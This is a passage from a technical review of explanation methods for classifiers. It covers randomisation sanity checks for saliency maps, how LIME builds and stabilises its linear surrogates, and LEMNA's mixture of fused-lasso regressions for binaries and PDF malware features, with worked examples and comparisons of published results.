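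The proposal also depends on whether a recognisable part of the input corresponds to a consistent pattern inside the network. Zeiler and Fergus took five photographs of dogs facing the camera, hid the same part of the face in each, and measured how often the activations changed in different directions between photographs. In the fifth layer, the disagreement score was 0.067 for the right eye, 0.069 for the left eye and 0.079 for the nose, against 0.107 for randomly chosen parts. By the seventh layer, the difference had almost disappeared. So an eye has something like a consistent pattern across dogs, at least in the last convolutional layer. The experiment is small and doesn't cover layers nearer the input, where shifting or turning an image slightly changes the activations dramatically.

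### Explanations that hardly change when the later layers do

An explanation of a class score should depend on the head. In *Local Explanation Methods*, Adebayo and colleagues tested this by replacing the weights of trained networks with random ones, starting at the output and working back towards the input. After each step they computed new saliency maps, which give every pixel an importance score, and compared them with the originals. Several methods produced similar maps even after the randomisation had ruined the network. They conjectured that low-level features dominate the explanations, and that a network's architecture largely determines those features, whatever its weights.

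If that were true of all explanation methods, explanations would mostly reflect the front layers and the input, and would be of little use for finding class features. In *A Note about*, their reply to Adebayo and colleagues, Sundararajan and Taly (2018) argued that the result came from how the maps had been compared. They looked at integrated gradients, a method that multiplies each pixel's difference from a reference image by an average gradient. With a black reference image, every black pixel gets a score of zero whatever the weights are. Nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical MNIST image are black, and these shared zeros push the rank correlation between any two such maps close to 1. The original comparison also ignored the sign of the scores, so a pixel that switched from evidence for a digit to evidence against it could count as unchanged.

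When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels, the correlation dropped to about 0.4 as soon as they randomized the output layer. Multiplying the same image by two unrelated random vectors gives a correlation of 0.42, so the remaining similarity came from the image. When they kept the signs instead, the correlation fell to zero.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues then reported more mixed results from a fuller study. Maps from plain gradients and GradCAM, which works from the last convolutional layer, changed when the weights were randomised, so both methods passed. Maps from Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back to the pixels, did not change. With integrated gradients, the signs changed almost at once, but the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had been randomised. In a second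 test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of them. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit. Some of the maps also looked strikingly like the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model.

The study did not include LIME or LEMNA. Both fit their surrogates to the classifier's outputs, so unlike Guided Backpropagation, they have no built-in reason to ignore the head. Even so, part of an explanation should survive a change of head. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) give the reason in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. They split the classifier at the boundary of the random layers, as in f(x) = h(φ(x)). If φ does not respond to some part of the input, neither can h(φ(x)), whatever h is. A faithful explanation must therefore give that part a score near zero both before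 and after the randomisation.

The experiment on VGG-16, an ImageNet network, kept every layer up to layer 12 and randomised the rest. Lake surfaces, skin and grass stayed irrelevant in the explanations, while the outline of a fish and the features of a face stayed prominent. Explaining the summed activations of the front layers φ, with no head attached, showed a related pattern. Someone who sees only the front layers can therefore find out which parts of an image have no influence on any class.

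Strong activations also tend to keep their influence under a random head. Take two equally large groups of units, with every activation in one group at least ten times as large as any in the other, and give them all random weights with a mean of zero. If the stronger group's total contribution is positive, the weaker group exceeds it with a probability of at most

arctan(1/10)/π ≈ 3%.

This follows from a theorem in the paper. It helps explain why a random head can produce a sensible-looking picture in which the striking parts of the image still stand out.

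Binder and colleagues further object that noise scores well on the randomisation test, since two maps of random noise are dissimilar enough for a top score. In their own experiments, Guided Backpropagation did badly on the test but beat the gradient methods when they covered the highest-scoring regions of 1,000 images and measured how far the prediction fell. They accept the test as a yes-or-no check on whether an explanation depends on the weights, but not as a way of ranking methods. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome also depends on the data. Plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation both passed on specially built tasks in which only one of several objects determined the label.

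*Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the test to a transformer-based image classifier, and takes the low similarity between maps before and after randomisation as a sign that the model relies on the highlighted regions. By Binder and colleagues' argument, this conclusion is too strong, because noisy maps would also have low similarity.

The test is more directly useful to someone who trains their own head on visible front layers. They can put a random head on the same layers and compare the two heads' explanations. If the supposed features of "cat" look much the same with both, they come from φ and the image and provide little information about cats.

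## LIME: explaining one decision with a weighted linear model

LIME explains a single decision with a linear model, but the classifier it explains can be of any kind. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME on random forests, support vector machines and Google's Inception image network. LIME adds little for a linear classifier, because the classifier's weights already show what each part of the input contributes.

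### The procedure

LIME first divides the input into parts that a person can recognise. These are words for text and superpixels for images, where a superpixel is a patch of neighbouring pixels with similar colours. A vector z of ones and zeros shows which parts are present, so the vector for the original input is all ones.

LIME then switches off a random selection of parts. This deletes a word, or covers a superpixel with grey or another colour. The classifier gives each altered copy a score or probability for the class in question, and LIME weights the copy by its closeness to the original:

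π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²),

where D is the distance between the copy and the original and σ is the kernel width. With a small σ, only copies very close to the original count.

Finally, LIME chooses the surrogate g that minimises

Σ π(z)·(f(x_z) − g(z))² + Ω(g),

where x_z is the altered copy and g(z) = v₀ + v₁z₁ + … + v_d·z_d. The weight v_j is the attribution of part j, and a positive value means that the part supports the class. The term Ω keeps the surrogate simple. In the original version it allows at most K non-zero weights. Finding the best K parts exactly is intractable, so LIME selects them with the lasso, a form of regression that pushes weak weights to zero, and then refits the weights by least squares.

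The standard software for images differs slightly. Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, give its default settings:

| Setting | Default for images | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Parts | Superpixels from the quickshift algorithm | Fixes the units of the explanation |
| Replacement | Mean colour of the superpixel | Defines "off" |
| Chance that a part stays on | 1/2 | Determines how different the copies are |
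| Kernel width | 0.25, with cosine distance | Determines how much distant copies count |
| Penalty | Ridge regression, strength 1 | Shrinks all weights towards zero |
| Number of copies | 1,000 | Trades random error against running time |

### A linear classifier as a test case

For example, a classifier with the score 2x₁ − x₂ + 0·x₃ gives the input (3, 2, 5) a score of 4. In this example, turning a feature off means setting it to zero.

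| Parts on | Altered input | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | (3, 2, 5) | 4 |
| 1, 3 | (3, 0, 5) | 6 |
| 2, 3 | (0, 2, 5) | −2 |
| 1, 2 | (3, 2, 0) | 4 |
| None | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |

The surrogate 6z₁ − 2z₂ fits every row, so the contributions are (6, −2, 0). If "off" instead means (2, 2, 5), switching off the second or third part changes nothing, and switching off the first lowers the score by 2. The surrogate becomes 2 + 2z₁ and the contributions become (2, 0, 0), although the classifier is the same.

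Garreau and Mardaoui proved that LIME's weights settle around a fixed limit as the number of copies grows. For a linear classifier, the limit for part j is

β_j = Σ λ_u·(x_u − r_u), summed over the pixels u in the part,

where λ_u is the classifier's weight for the pixel, x_u its value and r_u its replacement. The kernel width drops out.

This formula shows a problem with the default replacement. If a linear classifier gives every pixel in a superpixel the same weight, the differences from the mean colour cancel and the attribution is zero. A classifier that recognised lakes by their total amount of blue would get an explanation that ignored the lake. Early layers contain many colour detectors, so the replacement colour must be chosen carefully when searching for their features.

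The theorem's guarantee is weak for realistic settings. The number of copies it requires grows with the seventh power of the number of parts and with exp(4/σ²), a factor of about 6 × 10²⁷ at the default width. In practice, far fewer copies can be enough. Garreau and Mardaoui's runs on a linear classifier matched the formula with the default settings.

### When the output is a probability

The limit is also linear in the classifier, so if a score is the sum of two functions, its explanation is the sum of their explanations. This no longer holds after softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Suppose the example has one rival class whose score is always 0, so the probability is p = 1/(1 + exp(−s)). The third part still has no effect.

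| Parts on | Score s | Probability p |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 4 | 0.982 |
| 1 only | 6 | 0.998 |
| 2 only | −2 | 0.119 |
| Neither | 0 | 0.500 |

Kernel width changes the explanation of the probability, although it had no effect on the explanation of the score. With a very wide kernel, Garreau and Mardaoui's formula reduces to the average output with the part on minus the average with it off, which gives weights of (0.68, −0.20, 0). With a very narrow kernel, only the original and the copies with one part off matter, and the weights are (0.86, −0.02, 0). The evidence against the class now has a weight near zero because removing it raises the probability only from 0.982 to 0.998.

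A softmax probability also depends on the other classes' scores. If the third part raised the rival class's score, it would get a negative attribution for this class despite its weight of zero. A "feature of cats" found this way may partly be the absence of a feature of dogs. Explaining the class score before the softmax avoids this, although a deep network's scores are not linear in the parts either. LIME can also explain a label coded as 1 or 0, but then parts that change the probability without ever changing the label get little or no weight.

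Garreau and Mardaoui studied a simple non-linear detector that outputs 1 only if every pixel of some shape is bright. If the whole shape lies in one superpixel, that superpixel gets a weight of 1. If the shape crosses p superpixels and the kernel is wide, each gets about 1/2^(p−1). They describe this as an even division of the importance, but the total weight shrinks too. If the loop of a handwritten 6 crossed five superpixels, each would get about 1/16, for a total of about 5/16.

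### One photograph, three classes

Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to Inception's predictions for a photograph of a dog with an acoustic guitar. The network gave "electric guitar" a probability of 0.32, "acoustic guitar" 0.24 and "Labrador" 0.21. With the software's current defaults, LIME would divide such a photograph into roughly 60 superpixels, make 1,000 copies with about half the superpixels covered in each, and collect the network's probabilities for each copy. It would then fit one surrogate per class. All three surrogates can use the same copies and probabilities, because the network returns every class's probability at once.

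Ribeiro and colleagues kept ten superpixels for each class and greyed out the rest of the picture. The explanation for "electric guitar" included the fretboard, which acoustic and electric guitars share, so mistaking an acoustic guitar for an electric one looked reasonable. Each explanation took around ten minutes in 2016.

LIME's linear surrogate only approximates a deep network. Woods, Chen and Teuscher (2019), in *Adversarial Explanations for Understanding Image Classification Decisions and Improved Neural Network Robustness*, object that a linear surrogate cannot account for non-linear behaviour. One response is LEMNA's mixture of several linear models. The quality of the approximation can be measured with *R*², the proportion of the variation in the classifier's outputs that the surrogate reproduces, from 0 for none to 1 for all. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior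 in Deep Networks* (2026) treats LIME's explanations as meaningful only if the surrogate approximates the model well, so a reported explanation should include its *R*².

### Different explanations of the same image

LIME chooses its copies at random, so two runs can give different results. In *GLIME*, Tan, Tian and Li (2023) ran LIME with ten random seeds on each of 100 ImageNet photographs and compared the 20 highest-ranked superpixels from each run. They measured the overlap with the Jaccard index, which is the number of superpixels two lists share divided by the number that appear in either. At a kernel width of 0.25, the index was only about 0.4, even with more than 2,000 copies. The linear model's *R*² was close to zero.

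They blame the kernel. Their formula uses Euclidean distance, and with 20 parts and a width of 0.25, a copy with half its parts off gets a weight of about 10⁻⁷⁰. Almost every copy has negligible weight, and the ridge penalty pushes every attribution towards zero. Under the cosine distance that Garreau and Mardaoui give as the default, a copy with half its parts off gets a weight of about 0.5. This difference may explain why Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026), in *Inpainting Insights*, found default LIME much more stable. Over ten runs on each of 100 images, its rankings of the top ten superpixels had an average agreement of 0.889, where 1 is complete agreement. The two studies also used different networks and measures, so the figures are not directly comparable.

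As a remedy, Tan and colleagues' method, GLIME, builds closeness into the sampling, so that all copies count equally. They report stable explanations from 200–400 copies. This result needs caution for one of their two main variants, which leaves each part on with probability 1/(1 + exp(−1/σ²)). At a width of 0.25, that variant switches a part off about once in nine million draws. Several hundred copies would then nearly all be the original image, and explanations could agree perfectly without containing any information about individual parts. The other variant avoids this problem by adding random noise to the image instead of switching parts off. In a small test, ten people rated how well explanations of correct predictions matched their own understanding, and GLIME averaged 3.37 out of 5 against 2.96 for LIME. For help in understanding wrong predictions, the scores were 3.42 and 2.33.

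More copies help only up to a point. In *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, Pihlgren and Främling (2024) covered the pixels of 1,000 images step by step, once from least to most important and once from most to least important, and used the difference in the average prediction as a score. An unweighted version of LIME with random sampling scored 6.8% with 50 copies, 24.1% with 400 and 25.8% with 4,000 or 8,000. The poor result with 50 copies isn't surprising, because a surrogate with 49 parts and a constant has 50 unknowns.

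### The choice of parts

Pihlgren and Främling compared more than 300 combinations of settings and found that the results depended heavily on how the input was divided into parts and little on the formula for calculating attributions. Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of the division in *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, using a network that sorts scanned documents by type. They compared two superpixel algorithms with boxes drawn around the text and with a plain grid of 16 rectangles.

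| Parts | Agreement between runs | *R*² | Prediction as top parts return (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quickshift | 0.432 | 0.389 | 0.080 |
| SLIC, another superpixel algorithm | 0.792 | 0.218 | 0.374 |
| Text boxes | 0.933 | 0.557 | 0.764 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 0.975 | 0.508 | 0.589 |

Telnoff and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to using parts that match the document's structure. But the grid doesn't follow the text and still gave the most consistent explanations, so having few parts seems to matter at least as much for stability. Adding finer grids to the text boxes reduced agreement to as low as 0.615.

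The choice of parts also affected whether LIME exposed a shortcut. Many documents in the collection carry identification codes that reveal their type, and earlier studies had found that classifiers rely on them. In a sample of 60 documents, LIME with text boxes ranked the code first in 15. With SLIC superpixels, the code was among the top five parts in only five of those 15, and its average rank in the other ten was about 39, because the superpixels had merged the small code with its background. An analyst looking for class features could miss a decisive feature in the same way.

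Other remedies change how LIME forms or selects the parts. *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME* (2019) found that tuning quickshift improved the results on biological images by 36.55% over the default, and another algorithm did even better. *LIMEcraft* (2021) lets the user outline the parts by hand, which helps when one object partly covers another. In *Explaining Deep Convolutional Neural Networks for Image Classification* (2022), Wang, Pei and colleagues replace the random copies and the surrogate with a genetic algorithm that searches for a good set of superpixels. They report that it produces explanations within a minute, more than ten times faster than LIME. But the selected set has no weights, so it doesn't show how much each part matters.

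### Unnatural copies

A photograph with flat patches of colour looks unlike anything in the training data, and the classifier may respond to the patches themselves. Lindl and colleagues tried eight replacement colours on a picture of a sticking plaster, and LIME did not rank the plaster first with any of them. A replacement close to the original colour leaves the object visible, and the outline of a patch can also reveal what it covers.

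Their remedy fills the gaps with an inpainting model, a network that generates a plausible background. The model can put back what was removed, and in one case it restored some rose hips from traces left around the edge of the gap. Widening the gap by a few pixels prevented this. The altered images were much closer to real photographs than those of ordinary LIME, at a distance of 6.7 against 30.5 on a standard measure based on a network's activations. Explanation quality improved only from −1.63 to −1.82 (lower is better), and both methods' scores varied far more than that between images. Agreement between runs fell slightly, from 0.889 to 0.852, and the time per explanation rose from about 4 to 12 seconds.

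### From single explanations to a summary

The features of a class should recur across many inputs, so one explanation is not enough to find them. Ribeiro and colleagues proposed SP-LIME, short for submodular pick, to choose a few explanations that together represent a model. It puts the explanations in a table W with one row for each input i and one column for each part j, and fills it with the absolute values of the weights. The importance of a part is

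I_j = √(Σ_i W_ij),

and a selection of inputs scores the total importance of all the parts that appear in at least one of them. The method adds the input that raises this total most, then repeats until it reaches the number of explanations that a person is willing to read. This guarantees at least 1 − 1/e, or 63%, of the best possible total.

Suppose two documents have the words "posting" and "host" in their explanations and a third has only "god", all with a weight of 1. The importances of the three words are 1.41, 1.41 and 1. SP-LIME picks one of the first two documents, for a total importance of 2.83. The other would add nothing to that total, so SP-LIME picks the third document next.

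SP-LIME summarises a whole model rather than a single class, and it uses absolute weights, which don't show whether a word counts for or against a class. To find the key features of one class, an analyst would have to keep only the positive weights from explanations for that class. Images are harder to summarise because the word "host" is the same feature in every document, while superpixel 12 in one photograph is unrelated to superpixel 12 in another. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest comparing superpixels by colour or other features, but left this step for later work.

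### The original tests with users

Ribeiro and colleagues first tested LIME on text classifiers that could use at most ten words per document, so they knew which words LIME should find. It found more than 90% of them on average.

They then showed people two classifiers that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism". One had been trained on the original messages, which contained accidental clues. For example, 99% of the training messages with the word "Posting" belonged to "Atheism". The other had been trained on a version with many of these clues removed. The first was more accurate on newsgroup messages (94.0% against 88.6%) but less accurate on websites about religion (57.3% against 69.0%). Most participants, recruited online without expertise in machine learning, picked the classifier that did better on the websites. Participants did so more often with LIME than with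 a simpler method that removes one word at a time, and more often when SP-LIME chose the examples than when they were chosen at random. In a further experiment, participants deleted words that seemed irrelevant from the classifier that did worse on the websites. Three rounds took just under 11 minutes in total and improved its accuracy on the websites.

The best-known test of LIME used photographs of huskies and wolves. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 images in which every wolf, and no husky, stood in snow. They showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, first without explanations and then with them. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible clue rose from 12 to 25. The study had no comparison group that looked at the pictures twice without explanations, so part of the change may come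 from the second look.

This classifier was a linear model trained on the output of Inception's first max-pooling layer, so it combined visible front layers with a new head. LIME showed the students that the new head relied on snow, but not how Inception's own head uses the same layers.

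## LEMNA: explaining one decision with a mixture of linear models

LIME's surrogate adds up one contribution for each part of the input. Guo and colleagues developed LEMNA for classifiers where they expected such a sum to fail, especially recurrent networks that read machine code. A recurrent network takes in a sequence one element at a time and carries a state forward, so its response to one byte depends on the bytes around it. Like LIME, LEMNA makes altered copies of the input by switching off random features, but its surrogate is a mixture of several linear models, with a constraint that keeps neighbouring coefficients close in value.

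### Why bytes are harder than words

A compiled program is a long string of bytes, usually written as two-digit hexadecimal numbers. To turn it back into readable instructions, an analyst must find where each function (a self-contained block of code) starts. The networks that Guo and colleagues studied give every byte a probability of being the start of a function. In one of their examples, the sequence 90 90 90 90 83 ec 4c, a function starts at 83, and the network gives that byte a probability of 0.99. LEMNA ranks the 90 just before the 83 as the most important byte. This makes sense to a specialist, because compilers use 90, an instruction that does nothing, as padding in front of functions.

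Bytes often have meaning only in combination. The bytes 55 89 e5 are a standard opening for a function, in which 89 e5 copies one processor register into another. But 89 can also begin other instructions, and a linear surrogate gives it the same contribution whether or not e5 follows.

Guo and colleagues also object to the assumption that a classifier is roughly linear near the input. In a deep network, the linear region may be so small that many altered copies fall outside it, and a single line fitted to all of them will then be wrong at the input. They consider such errors tolerable in an image, where a few misplaced pixels at the edge of an object do little harm, but in machine code one wrongly highlighted byte can lead an analyst to misread the instruction.

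### Tying neighbouring coefficients together

LEMNA deals with dependence between features through the fused lasso. For a single linear model, this means choosing the coefficients β that minimise

Σ_i (y_i − β·x_i)², subject to Σ_j |β_j − β_(j−1)| ≤ S,

where x_i is the i-th altered copy, y_i is the classifier's output for it, and j runs from the second feature to the last. A small S forces neighbouring features to have similar coefficients, so they tend to enter the explanation as a group. For a hostile product review, Guo and colleagues want the explanation to be the phrase "not worth the price" instead of the single word "not".

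The constrained model is still a sum. If two tied bytes contribute 0.8 together, the surrogate predicts 0.4 when only one of them is present, while a classifier that needs both would give 0. The constraint groups the two bytes but does not represent that they work only together. It also cannot improve the fit to the copies, since it only rules out some coefficients. It does make the estimates steadier when there are many features and few copies, and LEMNA has 500 copies for sequences of up to 200 bytes.

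For these sequences, Guo and colleagues set S to 0.0001. The differences between neighbouring coefficients add up to at least the difference between the largest and the smallest, so no two coefficients in a linear model can differ by more than 0.0001. If the features are coded as on or off, switching off any byte changes the surrogate's prediction by almost the same amount, and the bytes are ranked by tiny differences. With raw byte values, which go up to 255, the effects could differ by about 0.026. For PDF files they set S to 10,000, because the features are relatively independent. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so a limit that large has no practical effect, and LEMNA becomes an ordinary mixture of regressions.

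Forcing neighbouring coefficients to be similar can also obscure which feature the classifier relies on. If the classifier's output is 1 when the first of two neighbouring bytes is on and 0 otherwise, an unconstrained linear model gives that byte a weight of 1 and its neighbour a weight of 0. With S near zero, the best fit gives each of them a weight of about 1/2.

### The mixture and how LEMNA fits it

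To handle non-linear classifiers, LEMNA uses K linear models, called components. It treats each output as if one of the components had produced it, with some random error:

y_i ~ Σ_k π_k · N(β_k·x_i, σ_k²).

Here N is a normal distribution with the given mean and variance, and π_k is the share of copies that belong to component k. The shares add up to 1, and each β_k must satisfy the fused lasso constraint.

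No formula gives the best values directly, so LEMNA uses expectation maximisation (EM), which starts from a guess and alternates between two steps. The E-step estimates how likely it is that component k produced copy i:

r_ik = π_k·N(y_i | β_k·x_i, σ_k²) / Σ_l π_l·N(y_i | β_l·x_i, σ_l²).

A copy therefore goes mostly to the component whose prediction comes closest to the classifier's output, allowing for the components' shares and variances. The M-step then updates the parameters. With n_k = Σ_i r_ik and N copies in total,

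π_k = n_k / N and σ_k² = Σ_i r_ik·(y_i − β_k·x_i)² / n_k.

LEMNA refits each β_k to the copies assigned to that component, under the fused lasso constraint. It alternates between assigning copies and refitting until the components stop changing. When there are more than two classes, LEMNA fits a separate mixture to each class, because a joint model would have many more parameters and need more copies.

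The explanation comes from only one of the K components. Guo and colleagues choose the one with "the best approximation of the local decision boundary" and rank the features by its coefficients. They don't give a formula for this choice.

The LEMNA paper mainly uses N = 500 copies and K = 6 components. It counts K × (2 + M) parameters in a mixture for M features, or 1,212 for 200 bytes and 822 for the 135 features of a PDF file. The fused lasso greatly restricts the byte model, but not the PDF model. An average component in the PDF model has about 83 copies from which to estimate 135 coefficients. Features already absent from a file cannot be switched off, so the effective number of coefficients is smaller, but a component could still fit its copies very closely without finding a pattern that holds for other copies.

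### An exclusive-or classifier

A classifier with two on/off features outputs 1 if exactly one of them is on, and 0 otherwise. The input to explain is (1, 1), and the four possible copies have equal weight.

| Copy | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The average output is 1/2 whether the first feature is on or off, and likewise for the second. The best fit for a single linear model with a constant term is therefore the constant 1/2, with a weight of zero for both features, even though switching off either feature at (1, 1) changes the output completely.

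Two linear models can fit all four copies exactly, in more than one way:

| Pair of components | Component that fits (1, 1) | Weights of the two features |
|---|---|---|
| z₁ and 1 − z₁ | 1 − z₁ | (−1, 0) |
| z₂ and 1 − z₂ | 1 − z₂ | (0, −1) |
| z₁ + z₂ and 2 − z₁ − z₂ | 2 − z₁ − z₂ | (−1, −1) |

The first pair attributes the output entirely to the first feature, and the second pair attributes it entirely to the second. The third is the most sensible explanation at (1, 1), where switching off either feature alone raises the output from 0 to 1. A pair can fit exactly and still be the wrong explanation, and which pair EM finds can depend on its starting guess.

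If the two features are neighbours, a small S helps here because it rules out the first two pairs, whose weights differ by 1, and allows the third, whose weights are equal. The PDF setting allows all three.

### The average prediction is still linear

Guo and colleagues argue that, with enough data, a mixture can approximate a non-linear boundary almost perfectly. But its average prediction for an input x is

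E[y | x] = Σ_k π_k·(β_k·x) = (Σ_k π_k·β_k)·x,

which is a single linear model whose coefficients are weighted averages of the components' coefficients. Adding a constant term to each component does not change this. In the exclusive-or example, the first pair with equal shares has an average of z₁/2 + (1 − z₁)/2 = 1/2, the same useless answer that one linear model gave. The paper does not mention this consequence, which follows from its own equation.

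The average stays linear because the shares π_k are the same for every input. If they depended on x, different components could dominate in different regions, and the average could be non-linear. In LEMNA's E-step, the assignment of a copy does depend on the copy, but only through a comparison with the classifier's output, which must already be known. Any gain from non-linearity must therefore come from how LEMNA picks the component for the explanation. The paper's loss function has no counterpart to LIME's closeness weights, so this choice must also make the explanation local.

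The README for the released code, *Black-box explanation of deep learning models using mixture regression models*, describes the general approach as a piecewise linear model but gives no rule for how LEMNA would assign inputs to pieces. It lists LEMNA in one place as a mixture regression with fused lasso and in another as "Fused LASSO regression", which could mean a single linear model. Anyone who plans to use the code should check which model it fits, and how it selects a component, before interpreting the results.

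### Tests on binaries and PDF files

Guo and colleagues trained four recurrent networks to detect where functions start in 2,200 programs. Each network handled code compiled at a different optimisation level, from O0 (none) to O3 (the most). A fifth, fully connected network classified PDF files as malicious or harmless, using features such as the presence of JavaScript. All five were at least 98.6% accurate.

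The first test measured the root mean square error (RMSE) between the classifier's probability for each test input and the surrogate's estimate. LIME and LEMNA each used 500 altered copies per input.

| Classifier | LIME's error | LEMNA's error | LIME's error divided by LEMNA's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function starts, O0 | 0.1784 | 0.0102 | 17.5 |
| Function starts, O1 | 0.1532 | 0.0196 | 7.8 |
| Function starts, O2 | 0.1527 | 0.0113 | 13.5 |
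| Function starts, O3 | 0.1750 | 0.0110 | 15.9 |
| PDF files | 0.1178 | 0.0264 | 4.5 |

The paper's text overstates these results. In its table, LIME's lowest error is 0.1178 and LEMNA's highest is 0.0264, both for PDF files, a ratio of 4.5. Even among the binaries, LIME's lowest error is 0.1527, 7.8 times LEMNA's highest. The text describes LEMNA's error as an order of magnitude smaller for both applications, and LIME's best result, given as 0.1532, as almost ten times LEMNA's worst, given as 0.0196.

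This error is also a weak test of an explanation, because it compares the two probabilities only at the original input. A surrogate that returned the classifier's probability for that input everywhere would have zero error but give no useful attributions. The interpretation of LEMNA's lower error also depends on which estimate Guo and colleagues used. If they used the mixture's average, that estimate was linear too, so LEMNA's advantage over LIME came from something other than non-linearity, such as the weighting of the copies or the penalties. If they used whichever component's prediction was closest to the classifier's output, the selection itself lowered the error. With six independent predictions whose errors are normally distributed and equally large on average, choosing the closest reduces the RMSE to about a quarter of that of a single prediction. The components of a mixture are not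 independent, but the calculation shows how much selection could contribute.

The other three tests are more informative, because they run the classifier again on inputs with changed features. Each test reports how often the classifier assigns the original label:

- The deduction test removes the top-ranked features from the input, so a good explanation should give a low rate.
- The augmentation test copies the values of these features into a random input from the opposite class, which should give a high rate.
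- The synthetic test keeps these features and gives all the others random values, which should also give a high rate.

For function starts, removing the top five bytes, 2.5% of a 200-byte sequence, lowered the rate to 25% or less, and removing 35 brought it close to zero. In the PDF augmentation test, five features were enough to change the label in 75% of cases. Synthetic inputs with only the top five features kept the original label 85–90% of the time. LEMNA beat both LIME and a random choice of features in all three tests, and on PDF files LIME did no better than the random choice. Guo and colleagues attribute LIME's result on PDF files to the sparse feature vectors, which they say make the decision boundary less smooth.

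They also varied the settings on the O0 classifier, using the top 25 features each time:

| Copies | Components | S | RMSE | Deduction | Augmentation | Synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 6 | 0.0001 | 0.0102 | 5.79% | 93.94% | 98.04% |
| 300 | 6 | 0.0001 | 0.0118 | 5.94% | 94.32% | 98.18% |
| 500 | 4 | 0.0001 | 0.0105 | 5.80% | 93.71% | 97.89% |
| 500 | 6 | 0.001 | 0.0114 | 5.83% | 93.21% | 97.73% |

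The results barely change, which Guo and colleagues take as evidence that LEMNA is not sensitive to its settings. The table has no row for K = 1, a single fused regression, which would have shown how much the mixture adds. A mixture without the fused lasso constraint would have shown how much the constraint adds.

Another useful baseline would have been the 25 bytes nearest to the suspected function start. The patterns that identify a start, such as the padding before it and the opening instructions after it, mostly lie close to it. A constraint that favours groups of neighbouring bytes may therefore do well on this task even if it does not reflect how the network decides. LIME and random selection are too weak as baselines to rule this out.

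The individual explanations are encouraging. On the O0 classifier, LEMNA highlighted the standard opening 55 89 e5, which begins 95% of functions at that level. At O1, it highlighted a "return" instruction just before the start, a clue that applies to 74% of functions at that level. The known rules covered only 30% of functions at the two highest levels. LEMNA also found less obvious clues, including the bytes ed 5e, which identify the start of one utility function even though its first byte, 31, is common elsewhere. For malicious PDF files, the main features were JavaScript and obfuscated JavaScript.

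These are the kind of class features that Wang and colleagues need, because they recur and an expert can name them. Guo and colleagues grouped identical explanations before choosing representative cases, and suggested clustering for larger collections. Bytes are as easy to match across inputs as words.

### An independent comparison in security

LEMNA did much worse in the most detailed independent test. *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security* (Warnecke, Arp and colleagues, 2019) compared it with five other methods on four systems: Drebin+, which detects Android malware from listed features of an app; Mimicus+, which uses Guo and colleagues' PDF features; DAMD, a convolutional network that reads Android bytecode; and VulDeePecker, a recurrent network that looks for vulnerabilities in source code.

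Two of the other methods, LIME and SHAP, also use altered copies. SHAP is similar to LIME but weights the copies so that the attributions match Shapley values, a way of dividing a payout fairly among the players of a game. The remaining three methods are plain gradients, integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), and they all need the weights of the whole network. LRP passes relevance back from the output to the input, keeping the total the same at every layer.

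To measure accuracy, Warnecke and colleagues removed the highest-ranked features one by one and recorded the score of the original class, much as in the deduction test. The table gives the area under the resulting curve. The score falls quickly when the explanation is good, so lower numbers are better.

| System | LEMNA | LIME | SHAP | Plain gradients | Integrated gradients | LRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
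| Drebin+ | 0.656 | 0.580 | 0.891 | 0.472 | 0.446 | 0.474 |
| Mimicus+ | 0.405 | 0.257 | 0.565 | 0.213 | 0.206 | 0.213 |
| DAMD | 0.983 | 0.919 | 0.966 | 0.858 | 0.499 | 0.504 |
| VulDeePecker | 0.764 | 0.571 | 0.869 | 0.856 | 0.574 | 0.625 |

LEMNA did worse than LIME on all four systems, including VulDeePecker, which has the kind of network and sequential input that Guo and colleagues intended LEMNA for. The PDF results contradict theirs most directly, because they found LIME no better than chance on the same set of features.

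The comparison isn't exact. Warnecke and colleagues wrote their own version of LEMNA, with three components instead of six, and set S to 0.001 for sequences. They also used a different network for the PDF files and did not test function-start detection. Still, Guo and colleagues' sensitivity test suggests that moderate changes in K and S matter little. LEMNA's advantage over LIME seems to depend on the implementation or the task, so it can't be assumed for a new task.

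LEMNA's explanations were also less selective. For one malicious Android app, 14 features had a relevance above 0.2 under LRP, on a scale from −1 to 1, compared with 2,048 under LEMNA. On VulDeePecker, LEMNA assigned high relevance to many tokens (the words and symbols of the code), which Warnecke and colleagues attribute to the fused lasso. This effect is to be expected, because the fused lasso constraint keeps all the coefficients nearly equal.

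Repeated runs on the same input often produced different explanations. The average overlap between the ten highest-ranked features was 42% for LEMNA on Drebin+ and VulDeePecker and 30% on Mimicus+. For the top 50 features on DAMD, it was 1.6%. LIME was slightly more stable but never reached 50%. The three methods that use the network's weights give the same result every time. The low DAMD figure is unsurprising because some apps in that collection have more than 500,000 features and both methods used only 500 copies.

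LEMNA was also slow. It took between 2.6 and 6.1 seconds per input on three of the systems and about 690 seconds on DAMD, while LIME took less than a second on all four. LEMNA needed about an hour for the largest app. Guo and colleagues had reported about ten seconds per explanation for their own, smaller inputs.

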